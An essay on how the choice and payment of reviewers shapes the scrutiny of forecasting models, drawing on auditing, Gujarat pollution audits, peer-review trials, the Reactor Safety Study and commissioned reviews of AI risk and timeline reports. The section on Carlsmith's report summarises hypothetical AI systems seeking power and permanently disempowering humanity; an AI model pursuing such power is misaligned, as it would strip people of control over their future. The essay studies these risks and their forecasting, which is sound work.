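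Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. About two thirds of the groups never failed, but the worst failed 419 tests, because voting cannot correct a mistake shared by most of the programs in a group. None of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so using Codex alone would have beaten the average vote, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

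In METR's data on other tasks, Ududec (2025, *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*) also found unexplained groups of AI models with correlated results. Ten agents that rebuild a forecasting model from the same description may therefore misread it in the same way. If they follow it faithfully, they will copy every judgement call in it.

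## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A team that rebuilds a model from its description usually inherits the author's judgement calls. A reviewer can object to them, but someone has normally chosen that reviewer, written the questions and paid the fee. Independence has several conditions, and a reviewer can meet only some of them.

### How an honest review can lean

Suppose the woman who built the toy timeline model with a four-month doubling time wants a review. She knows a dozen competent people and asks the three whose work she most respects, as people who write or fund AI risk reports often do. They respect her work too, partly because they agree with her that the recent trend is the better guide. All three give their honest opinion, and none asks how the forecast would change with a seven-month doubling time. Her choice of reviewers has determined the outcome before anyone is paid. A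 client can also pick opponents, as the CIA did in 1976 when it gave its estimates of Soviet strength to a panel of known hawks called Team B.

The source of the money matters less than what the reviewer must do to get it. A flat fee fixed in advance gives the reviewer no reason to prefer one verdict, but a fee due only when the client accepts the review gives them a reason to write what the client wants. Hope of repeat work can have the same effect, because a reviewer with several clients soon notices which ones hire them again. The ERROR project creates the opposite incentive by paying reviewers more for finding serious errors.

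The author's questions and the reviewer's access also limit what she will hear. If she asks whether the spreadsheet does what the write-up describes, readers learn nothing about the doubling time from a truthful yes. A reviewer who has only the write-up cannot find a wrong logarithm in the code, and one who has the code still needs the earlier drafts to see which versions she tried and dropped. She may also control which reviews are published. If two of four reviewers object to the doubling time and she releases only the other two reviews, readers see a biased sample, even if every review is honest.

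Company auditors are supposed to protect investors, but the companies they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most auditors do not knowingly give in to pressure to slant their conclusions. The pressure builds up gradually, and the auditors go on believing that outsiders exaggerate the problem. Moore and colleagues call this "moral seduction". Their argument implies that a reviewer's sincere assurance of independence is poor evidence of it.

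Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this theory in experiments. Ties to an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests they believed what they said.

Audit reforms have often let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop auditors from selling a list of other services to companies they audited. After the big accounting firms lobbied Congress, it settled for making companies disclose the fees. A 2002 law required the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years, but the company could keep the same firm.

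Nelson, a critic of this diagnosis, replied that the auditing profession deserved trust and that reformers should collect more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, since nobody had yet changed how a real audit market worked and measured the result.

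### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average. For most plants, this was less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

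The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to a new system:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. It measured the same pollutants in the same places and gave no warning.
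4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the agency's.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the agency made the same surprise visits to a random sample of them, but these visits did not affect the auditors' pay.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as legal when the agency found it was over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%, and closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the agency's. Plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they were polluting. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under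 the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest or more skilled people. The difference also suggests that many auditors knew when their reports were false, since someone who sincerely misjudged pollution would be unlikely to do so only at the plants that paid him. Moral seduction may explain company audits better than it explains these pollution audits.

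Parts of the system would transfer easily to forecasting models. A funder could collect review fees in a pool, set them in advance and draw reviewers at random from a list of qualified people. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment could not separate the effects. Random assignment and flat fees might have achieved much less without the agency's visits.

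Model review has no equivalent of those visits. The agency could return to the same chimney within weeks, but nobody can measure the accuracy of a forecast about 2032 until then. A funder could hire a second reviewer and compare the two, but rewarding agreement would encourage both to give the conventional opinion. The funder could also plant a few small errors in the model and count how many the reviewer finds, which would test diligence but not judgement.

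### What reviewers catch

Medical journals have tested peer reviewers by planting mistakes in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent them three test papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

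If every major error were equally easy to spot and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers who each found 2.6 errors would together find between five and six. In practice they would probably find fewer, because they tend to notice the same things. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40% of the rest.

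Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also concluded that emails reminding them to use reporting checklists probably have little or no effect. All these experiments rely on known errors, so they can't measure how often reviewers question a defensible choice. But if reviewers miss most plain mistakes, a review that reports none is weak evidence that there are none.

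Paying reviewers might make them try harder. David Maslove and Christopher Cotton of Queen's University led a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, which offered $250 per review in alternating two-week blocks. CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?* gives the main results:

| | Offered $250 | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 52.7% | 47.8% |
| Completed a review | 49.8% | 42.2% |

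With 715 invitations, the difference in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance, and NeuroDojo's *A test of pay for peer review* (2025) treats it as no difference. The offer of payment seems to have mainly affected people who had already agreed to review. About 94% of them delivered a review with the offer, compared with 88% without it. Paid reviews also arrived about a day sooner. If the journal paid $250 for every completed review, it would spend roughly $1,600 for each additional review it gained.

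*Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) found no difference in review quality between the groups, based on editors' ratings of 205 of the 333 reviews. However, an editor's rating is a less objective measure than a count of planted errors, and editors left more than a third of the reviews unrated.

Effects were larger at *Biology Open*. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* reports that paid reviews there took 4.6 working days, compared with 38 for unpaid ones, with no loss of quality. Journal Metrics (2026) describes a later, larger rollout in which reviewers received £220 only if they finished on time and an editor judged the review adequate. Acceptance rose from 23% to 67%, and the average wait for a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. The deadline probably explains some of the gain in speed.

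At both journals, an editor chose the reviewers, and the fee did not depend on whether they liked the paper. The trials are good evidence that paying reviewers on those terms does no obvious harm, but they did not test what happens when the author chooses and pays the reviewers.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the risk of reactor accidents. It wanted to use the results to advise Congress on a law that limited the industry's liability. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. The study took three years and cost millions of dollars.

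No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team calculated the probability of one from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. It used event trees, which start with one fault, such as a burst pipe, and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. The team analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. When the final report came out in October 1975, the press release gave the chance of someone living near a plant dying in a reactor accident as one in five billion per year.

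The regulator's own staff had reviewed the study and approved. Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, thought some of the consequence calculations were optimistic but reported "substantial agreement" with the conclusion that the risk was very low. Congressman Morris Udall was less satisfied, and in March 1977 he asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, to have a group that included outside critics write a new summary. The NRC agreed to form a group but wanted it to review other people's comments and newer methods instead of writing a new summary. Udall insisted that the group concentrate on what the study did and did not show about safety, and the final charter included the study's "achievements and limitations".

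Levine, one of the study's leaders and by then the NRC's head of research, recruited the physicist Harold Lewis to chair the review. Together they redrafted the charter, which set the reviewers' questions, and drew up the list of members.

The seven members had mixed allegiances. Frank von Hippel of Princeton had publicly criticised the study. Herbert Kouts had held Levine's job at the NRC, and Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund. During the review, another member, Robert Budnitz, agreed to become Levine's deputy. Lewis kept him on and told the NRC's chairman that the panel as a whole needed balance, but not every member had to be neutral.

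The panel's report was harsh for a group with these ties. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method but were certain that it had understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the estimated risk of a core melt was too high or too low. The study allowed for an error of a factor of five either way. They thought this was too small but could not give a better figure.

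Their clearest example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. The study made two estimates. If the rods failed independently, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, the figure would be 10⁻⁶. The study then took the geometric mean:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

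An ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high. The low estimate was absurd because it ignored the shared causes of failure that the calculation was meant to capture, yet it pulled the answer down a thousandfold. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The effect on the estimate for the whole shutdown system was much smaller. NRC staff later used a fault at a German reactor to estimate the system's chance of failure, and got a figure four to five times the study's.

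One of the team's arbitrary steps raised the estimated risk. The team "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of accident 10% of the probability of the neighbouring categories. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" too, and remarked that people would have protested if it had lowered the risk.

The summary was one-sided. It compared reactors favourably with other dangers, and its charts of deaths left out later deaths from cancer. Critics of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label these figures "early fatalities", but the team did not. The team had also told critics that contamination of a river would stay well below the legal limit, but Lewis and colleagues calculated ten times the limit from the study's own numbers.

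The panel was less critical of the team's motives. A team member named Gilbert had proposed two ways to discuss quality control in reactor construction. The team could look only for evidence that the controls worked, or it could consider the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred the second, but the final report left out the section. The team said the section was not relevant to its task. Gilbert told the panel that Rasmussen and Levine had been right to omit it, because opponents of nuclear power could easily have misused the facts.

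The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, alleged deliberate dishonesty. Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge but strongly disapproved of the team even considering the one-sided approach. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report. If Gilbert gave the real reason, the omission was a motivated choice, whether or not anyone was dishonest. Levine had more at stake on this issue than on any other in the review, and he had helped pick the panel. Nothing shows that this influenced the panel's verdict, but the verdict would have been more credible if he had had no part in choosing the panel.

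The NRC acted on the report within months. In a statement to Congress, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), withdrew any past endorsement of the summary and said the NRC no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. He also accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate. Staff could distribute the study only with the panel's criticisms attached, and could not use its probabilities as the main basis for a decision. They could still use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents.

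The two sides mostly agreed about the uncertainty. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen accepted the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the panel's work with reviews from the power companies' institute, finds the study's error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13. But it also concludes that the study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, while Lewis's panel had declined to say whether the risk was overstated. The industry may have been right about that, but the finding on uncertainty deserves more confidence because people with opposing interests reached it.

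### Do only insiders know enough?

Many people defend friendly reviewers by saying that nobody else understands the work. An auditor who also advises a company, for example, knows its books better than a stranger. Lewis made a similar argument when he kept Budnitz, rejecting the idea that "only those who have no prior experience in a subject are credible". His panel found that a very large share of the people competent to review the Reactor Safety Study worked in the reactor industry, where they "surely" felt some inhibitions.

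This is a good reason to include insiders, but not to let the author choose them or control their pay. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more truthfully once the plants they audited no longer hired them.

Outsiders can also do more than the objection implies. A reader needed some statistics but little experience of reactors to see what was wrong with the control-rod calculation. Much of the panel's difficulty came from poor documentation, because readers had to go from the main report through one appendix after another to find a calculation. Clearer records would have reduced the need for inside knowledge. But producing the better estimate of shutdown failure required knowledge of the history of reactor faults.

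The objection is strongest in small fields, where everyone competent to review a model may know its author. Lewis responded by balancing critics with defenders and letting them argue. That can work well on disputed points, but it is unlikely to expose an assumption that both sides share.

An unpaid committee of American and foreign experts reviewed a later study of reactor risk, NUREG-1150, and held public meetings with the people who had done the work. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office, which had produced the study, also formed the committee.

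## Commissioned reviews of AI risk and timeline reports

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, also chose the reviewers of its own research. In the early 2020s, its staff wrote several long reports on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, partly to help the funder decide how much to prioritize AI risk. It published nearly all the expert reviews of its main report on the danger, including two with risk estimates thousands of times lower than the report's.

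### Six premises

The author was Joseph Carlsmith, one of Open Philanthropy's research analysts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power (65%).
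2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
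6. Catastrophe: the loss destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

The estimate is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The probabilities are the model's parameters, and the division into these six steps is its main structural choice. Modest disagreements about the probabilities compound quickly, so someone who set each one a fifth lower than Carlsmith did would get 1.3% instead of 5%. Carlsmith called his figure "highly-unstable" and said he cared more about laying out the arguments than about the number.

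### Choosing the reviewers

Ben Garfinkel's completed copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* shows the standard form that reviewers filled in. Open Philanthropy asked whether the project made sense, what the key argument was, and what seemed unclear or unconvincing. It then went through the argument in stages, inviting objections and rough probabilities. Reviewers sent their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who would pass on anything they didn't ask him to keep private. They could also ask Carlsmith questions while they read.

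Twelve people let Open Philanthropy publish their reviews. They included philosophers, AI safety researchers, an anonymous software engineer from an AI research team and an anonymous computer scientist. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format, so readers cannot tell whether it would have changed the overall pattern of the reviews.

A reader asked why the list of reviewers had so few mainstream machine-learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that he and his colleagues had approached some people because they expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some reviewers had answered a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and a few came by other routes. He said he would welcome reviews from more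 machine-learning researchers, but their reaction had not been the priority.

This was much better than asking only sympathetic colleagues, but the review was not fully independent. Garfinkel, for instance, had already come across many of the report's points in earlier drafts and in conversations with Carlsmith.

### What they disagreed about

The reviewers' overall probabilities ran from above 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, to 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The higher figure is more than three million times the lower. The median was about 3%, but it means little for a group that Open Philanthropy had partly picked for its opposing views. The answers to the separate premises are more useful. Here are Carlsmith's and those of seven reviewers, in per cent:

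| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
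| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted anyone would build such systems by 2070, but thought dangerous ones would very probably do great damage. The engineer was almost sure they would exist, but expected early accidents to teach people how to prevent the worst failures. If Open Philanthropy had published only the totals, the two reviewers would have seemed to agree.

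The answers were also less independent than the spread suggests, since everyone had read Carlsmith's figures before giving their own. Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three premises in a row. Four of the eleven reviewers who put a number on incentives chose Carlsmith's 80%. They may have agreed with him, but a reviewer with no strong view about a premise can easily keep his number.

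Some reviewers criticized the argument's structure. Soares and Kokotajlo worried that a long chain of premises lowers the final probability, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability and forget how much the earlier steps imply about the later ones. Soares thought the argument should instead list everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and he replaced the six steps with three. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall figure of 65%, so about a third of his estimate did not come from the multiplication.

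Garfinkel questioned the kind of AI system the report describes. He pointed out that large networks of people and machines do engineering, so a system that automated it might consist of many separate parts. If such a system went wrong, the cause might be how people had connected the parts rather than how they had trained any one of them. He found the report least convincing on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful and therefore seek it.

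Thorstad also asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, and his figure of 0.1% for alignment difficulty reflects how much he thought was missing. He later developed the objection into a paper. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A form with space only for probabilities would have recorded his disagreement but not where he thought the argument failed.

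### The author's replies

Open Philanthropy published the reviews with Carlsmith's replies written into them. Carlsmith called Garfinkel's point about connected parts important and useful, and agreed that predicting Google's behaviour as if it were one very big person would often give wrong answers. But he thought developers would still need machine learning for the basic thinking inside each part, which would leave much of the original problem in place.

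Garfinkel also asked whether disempowerment would include a world in which computer copies of human brains had taken over the economy. Carlsmith answered that this depended partly on whether such copies were human, and that it was unclear whether his definition applied if they had gained power through a series of voluntary trades. Two people could therefore expect the same future but give different probabilities for the fifth premise.

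The reviews had little visible effect on the model. Aschenbrenner (2021) dated his answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* 10 August, four months after Carlsmith had made the report public. According to the form, the reviews were a way to improve the next version. The June 2022 version keeps the six premises and the 5% estimate. In a note in its abstract, Carlsmith reports that his estimate had since risen above 10%, further from the reviewers' median, but doesn't explain why.

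### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger review through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and also asked for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

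According to Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecasters first worked alone, using almost the same form as the earlier reviewers, with one added question about whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a different answer from estimating the overall probability directly. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and revise their answers. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

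The table compares those medians with Carlsmith's answers and with the medians of the twelve earlier reviews, leaving out reviewers who gave no separate figure for a premise.

| | Carlsmith | Earlier reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
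| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | about 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They broadly accepted that people would build dangerous systems, but expected people to stop the damage long before humanity lost control.

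Disempowerment was the weakest step in the argument according to the superforecasters, whom an outside company had recruited. The earlier reviewers' median for it was slightly above Carlsmith's, which could have made it look like one of the safer steps. We would expect this difference if the earlier group included many people who already took the danger seriously. The choice of people probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because the superforecasters also answered two years later and discussed their answers as a team.

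Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. The same calculation for the earlier reviewers gives about 9%, three times their median total. The product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so the superforecasters' gap is poor evidence for Soares's complaint about long chains of premises.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He said he had also allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk lower than he did. That last reason could excuse an author from responding to almost any low forecast. Carlsmith recognised that, because a higher figure from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, a lower one had to make him less confident.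 He said that these results and similar evidence had left him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he gave no new number.

His reply is strongest on the sixth premise. Whether the loss of human control would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and skill at predicting events gives nobody special authority on it. But using Carlsmith's 95% for that premise would only slightly more than double the product of the superforecasters' answers, to about 0.5%. Most of the gap comes from different answers about what people would do after AI systems had started to cause serious harm, and good forecasters might well have an edge on that sort of question.

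Carlsmith also edited the published data after talking to Good Judgment. One forecaster had answered under two definitions, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. Another had entered 0.01% for several questions, and Carlsmith replaced those figures because he thought the written review implied something else. He disclosed both changes, and neither affected the May 2023 medians, which came from later forecasts. Even so, someone other than the author under review should make such corrections.

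Carlsmith kept his numbers, but publishing the disagreement showed readers that his estimate depends heavily on the fourth and fifth premises and that other informed people gave both much lower probabilities. It did not show why he chose his numbers. Still, his employer paid for and published a forecast that put the risk at a fifth of his report's estimate.

### Biological anchors and explosive growth

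The AI timeline reports relied heavily on one another. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, started from the amount of computing it would take to train a human brain and estimated when developers could afford that much for an AI system, with a median date of 2050. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, one by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and one by Epoch AI, adopted her method for estimating how much computing AGI would need. A fault in that method would affect all three models, even if different people had reviewed each.

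Cotra's colleagues began to build on her report while it was still a draft. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set out partly to test it. Cotra gave a 50% chance that by 2050 there would be AI powerful enough to make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and an 80% chance by 2100. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such numbers, and concluded that it did not. He gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive growth of 30% a year this century. His report was not an independent check of Cotra's work, because she had given him "extensive guidance and support".

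Davidson's own report received more outside scrutiny. Six people, including the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, reviewed drafts in depth, and another reviewer checked the code. One of the six was David Roodman, whose model of long-run growth the report assesses.

The economist Ben Jones also commented, and his published exchange with Davidson went into more detail than most of the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Jones declined to give a probability. He first questioned Davidson's argument that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, so another tenfold rise to 30% could not be ruled out. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting figure, which nobody knows. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year look possible. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. He kept it as an answer to people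 who reject fast growth out of hand, since an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% in the same way. A version of it is still the first of three arguments in Davidson's published summary, which also warns that the early data are highly uncertain.

They then argued about bottlenecks. If AI makes half of the economy's tasks infinitely productive, the other half still limits total output. In a standard growth model, output rises by a factor of:

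2^(−1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how easily plentiful things can replace scarce ones. The further it is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Jones said that with the usual value, income would rise by only 50%, which implies a ρ of about −1.7. Davidson said that a standard value was −0.5, which makes the economy four times as large. Unlike a rival forecast from Jones, the exchange shows readers that the result depends on ρ, which two values informed people would defend, and whether each one raises or lowers the answer.

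### From 2040 to 2030

Davidson's next model went badly out of date. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimated how fast AI would go from doing a fifth of people's cognitive work to doing all of it. The report, on the website of Open Philanthropy, measures progress by the "effective compute" behind the largest AI system:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

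As AI takes over more research, the first two factors grow faster. Davidson's best guesses implied full automation around 2040. In 2025 Kokotajlo, by then at AI Futures, wrote that some key parameters in Davidson's model had been far off, and that correcting them moved the median to about 2030. He was defending AI Futures' model and wanted to show that large corrections are normal in this field.

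*Takeoff speeds update*, published early in 2025, describes a shift of the same size and attributes it to two changes in the model. It now assumes that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and that full automation needs 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶.

| Version of the takeoff model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
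| Lower computing requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both changes, with spending limits and a range of scenarios | 2030 on average |

The fourth row is easy to check by hand. The author put the best systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ operations, so that figure had to grow by a factor of 200,000. At 12-fold growth a year, that takes just under five years.

Reviewers had not caught this, although Davidson had asked for comments. An engineer who worked on the model recalled that its basic form existed by December 2021, and that Davidson spent the next year adding features, responding to feedback and testing how robust the results were.

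Part of the answer is that some of the evidence did not exist yet. The new growth rate comes from measurements that Epoch AI published after the report. The lower requirement rests on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Nobody could have estimated that figure in early 2023, and the update's author admits it is hard to support. Half of what Kokotajlo called a correction therefore replaces one judgement call with a better-informed one.

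A commenter who had drawn one of the report's diagrams had questioned the requirement as soon as the report came out. Using the online version of the model, the commenter lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ and changed two related settings. Runaway AI progress in the model then began in mid-2028. The lower figure was an alternative estimate, and nobody could prove that Davidson's was wrong. Other critics thought the dates should be later. Kannegieter, who studied the report and presented his findings to Davidson, offered five arguments for this view, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

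The growth rate is harder to excuse, because it described a trend already under way. A reviewer could have compared it with recent AI systems, but that requires collecting data, which people asked by a funder for comments seldom do. The model's inputs also change so fast that a single review would not have been enough, and somebody would have had to add new measurements every year.

### Reviews since 2025

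No single way of reviewing newer reports has replaced the one Open Philanthropy used for these. AI Futures has paid outside critics for finding mistakes after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought together people who disagree to look for the source of their dispute, as in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Epoch AI stays closest to the older practice of asking experts for written reviews and publishing them.

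A careful reader can spot a questionable assumption in a model but may miss a faulty fit, as a review of one of Epoch's earlier models shows. In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) examined the method behind the Direct Approach, which uses the Chinchilla scaling law. He objected to the assumption that human judges reason like ideal ones, only more slowly. He was right to focus on this, since the size of the slowdown could move the forecast by decades. He also remarked that the scaling law had enough free parameters to fit almost anything, but he did not refit it. Nobody discovered that the fit was faulty until Epoch's own researchers refitted the law the following year. Sempere had no time to examine the forecasts that went into the model.

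Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more ambitious model, in which investment in AI leads to automation, automation speeds up growth, and growth pays for more investment. Epoch asked its reviewers to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses, make recommendations, and advise on figures. It did not ask for rival forecasts. Both published reviews deal mainly with the model's structure and presentation.

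Ben Golub, an economist, was enthusiastic and recommended publication. His main concern was that the model uses a constant for how much human and AI work depend on each other. He expected that relationship to change as AI improved, and thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if it did. He did not advise Epoch to change this version.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was much harsher. He thought the model made "fatal" assumptions that amounted to ignoring AI systems faster or better than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less extreme than what he considered most likely, and he suspected that no parameter settings would reproduce his view. He said he was unsure how the model handled several points, and he may have missed parts of the answer because he spent only about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections.

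When Epoch AI launched the model, it acknowledged other weaknesses, including that under the default settings the simulated world immediately spends a fifth of its output on AI. It advised readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. It also published both reviews and thanked the two reviewers. But Greenblatt's main objection, that the model left out the most important part of the problem, appeared in his review and not in the announcement.

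## Red teams and devil's advocates

Epoch AI got a harsh review of GATE only because one of its two reviewers happened to object to the model. An organisation that wants harsh criticism can instead assign a red team, or a single devil's advocate within a group, to attack the model. A reviewer, by contrast, owes the client a balanced verdict and may truthfully report that the model is sound. A sincere dissenter attacks the model without being asked, because they believe it is wrong.

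Assigning an analyst to criticise a forecast is supposed to solve two problems. The first is that she can lose friends or a promotion by criticising a colleague's work, so she may keep quiet. If her boss has told her to do it, her colleagues can hardly hold it against her. The second is that people defer to experts and let a doubtful assumption pass because they presume the author knows best, whereas an analyst told to find faults has to look for them.

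But the author knows about the orders too, and can dismiss her objections as part of the job. She can also satisfy her boss with a long list of trivial objections.

### Actors and believers

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested how much assigning someone to disagree weakens their criticism. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the experimenters had prepared in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some versions, another person argued for a high award. Participants were told either that he believed this or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts.

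Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. This is surprising for the advocate known to agree, who believed the argument. Apparently the assignment alone was enough to weaken the argument's effect.

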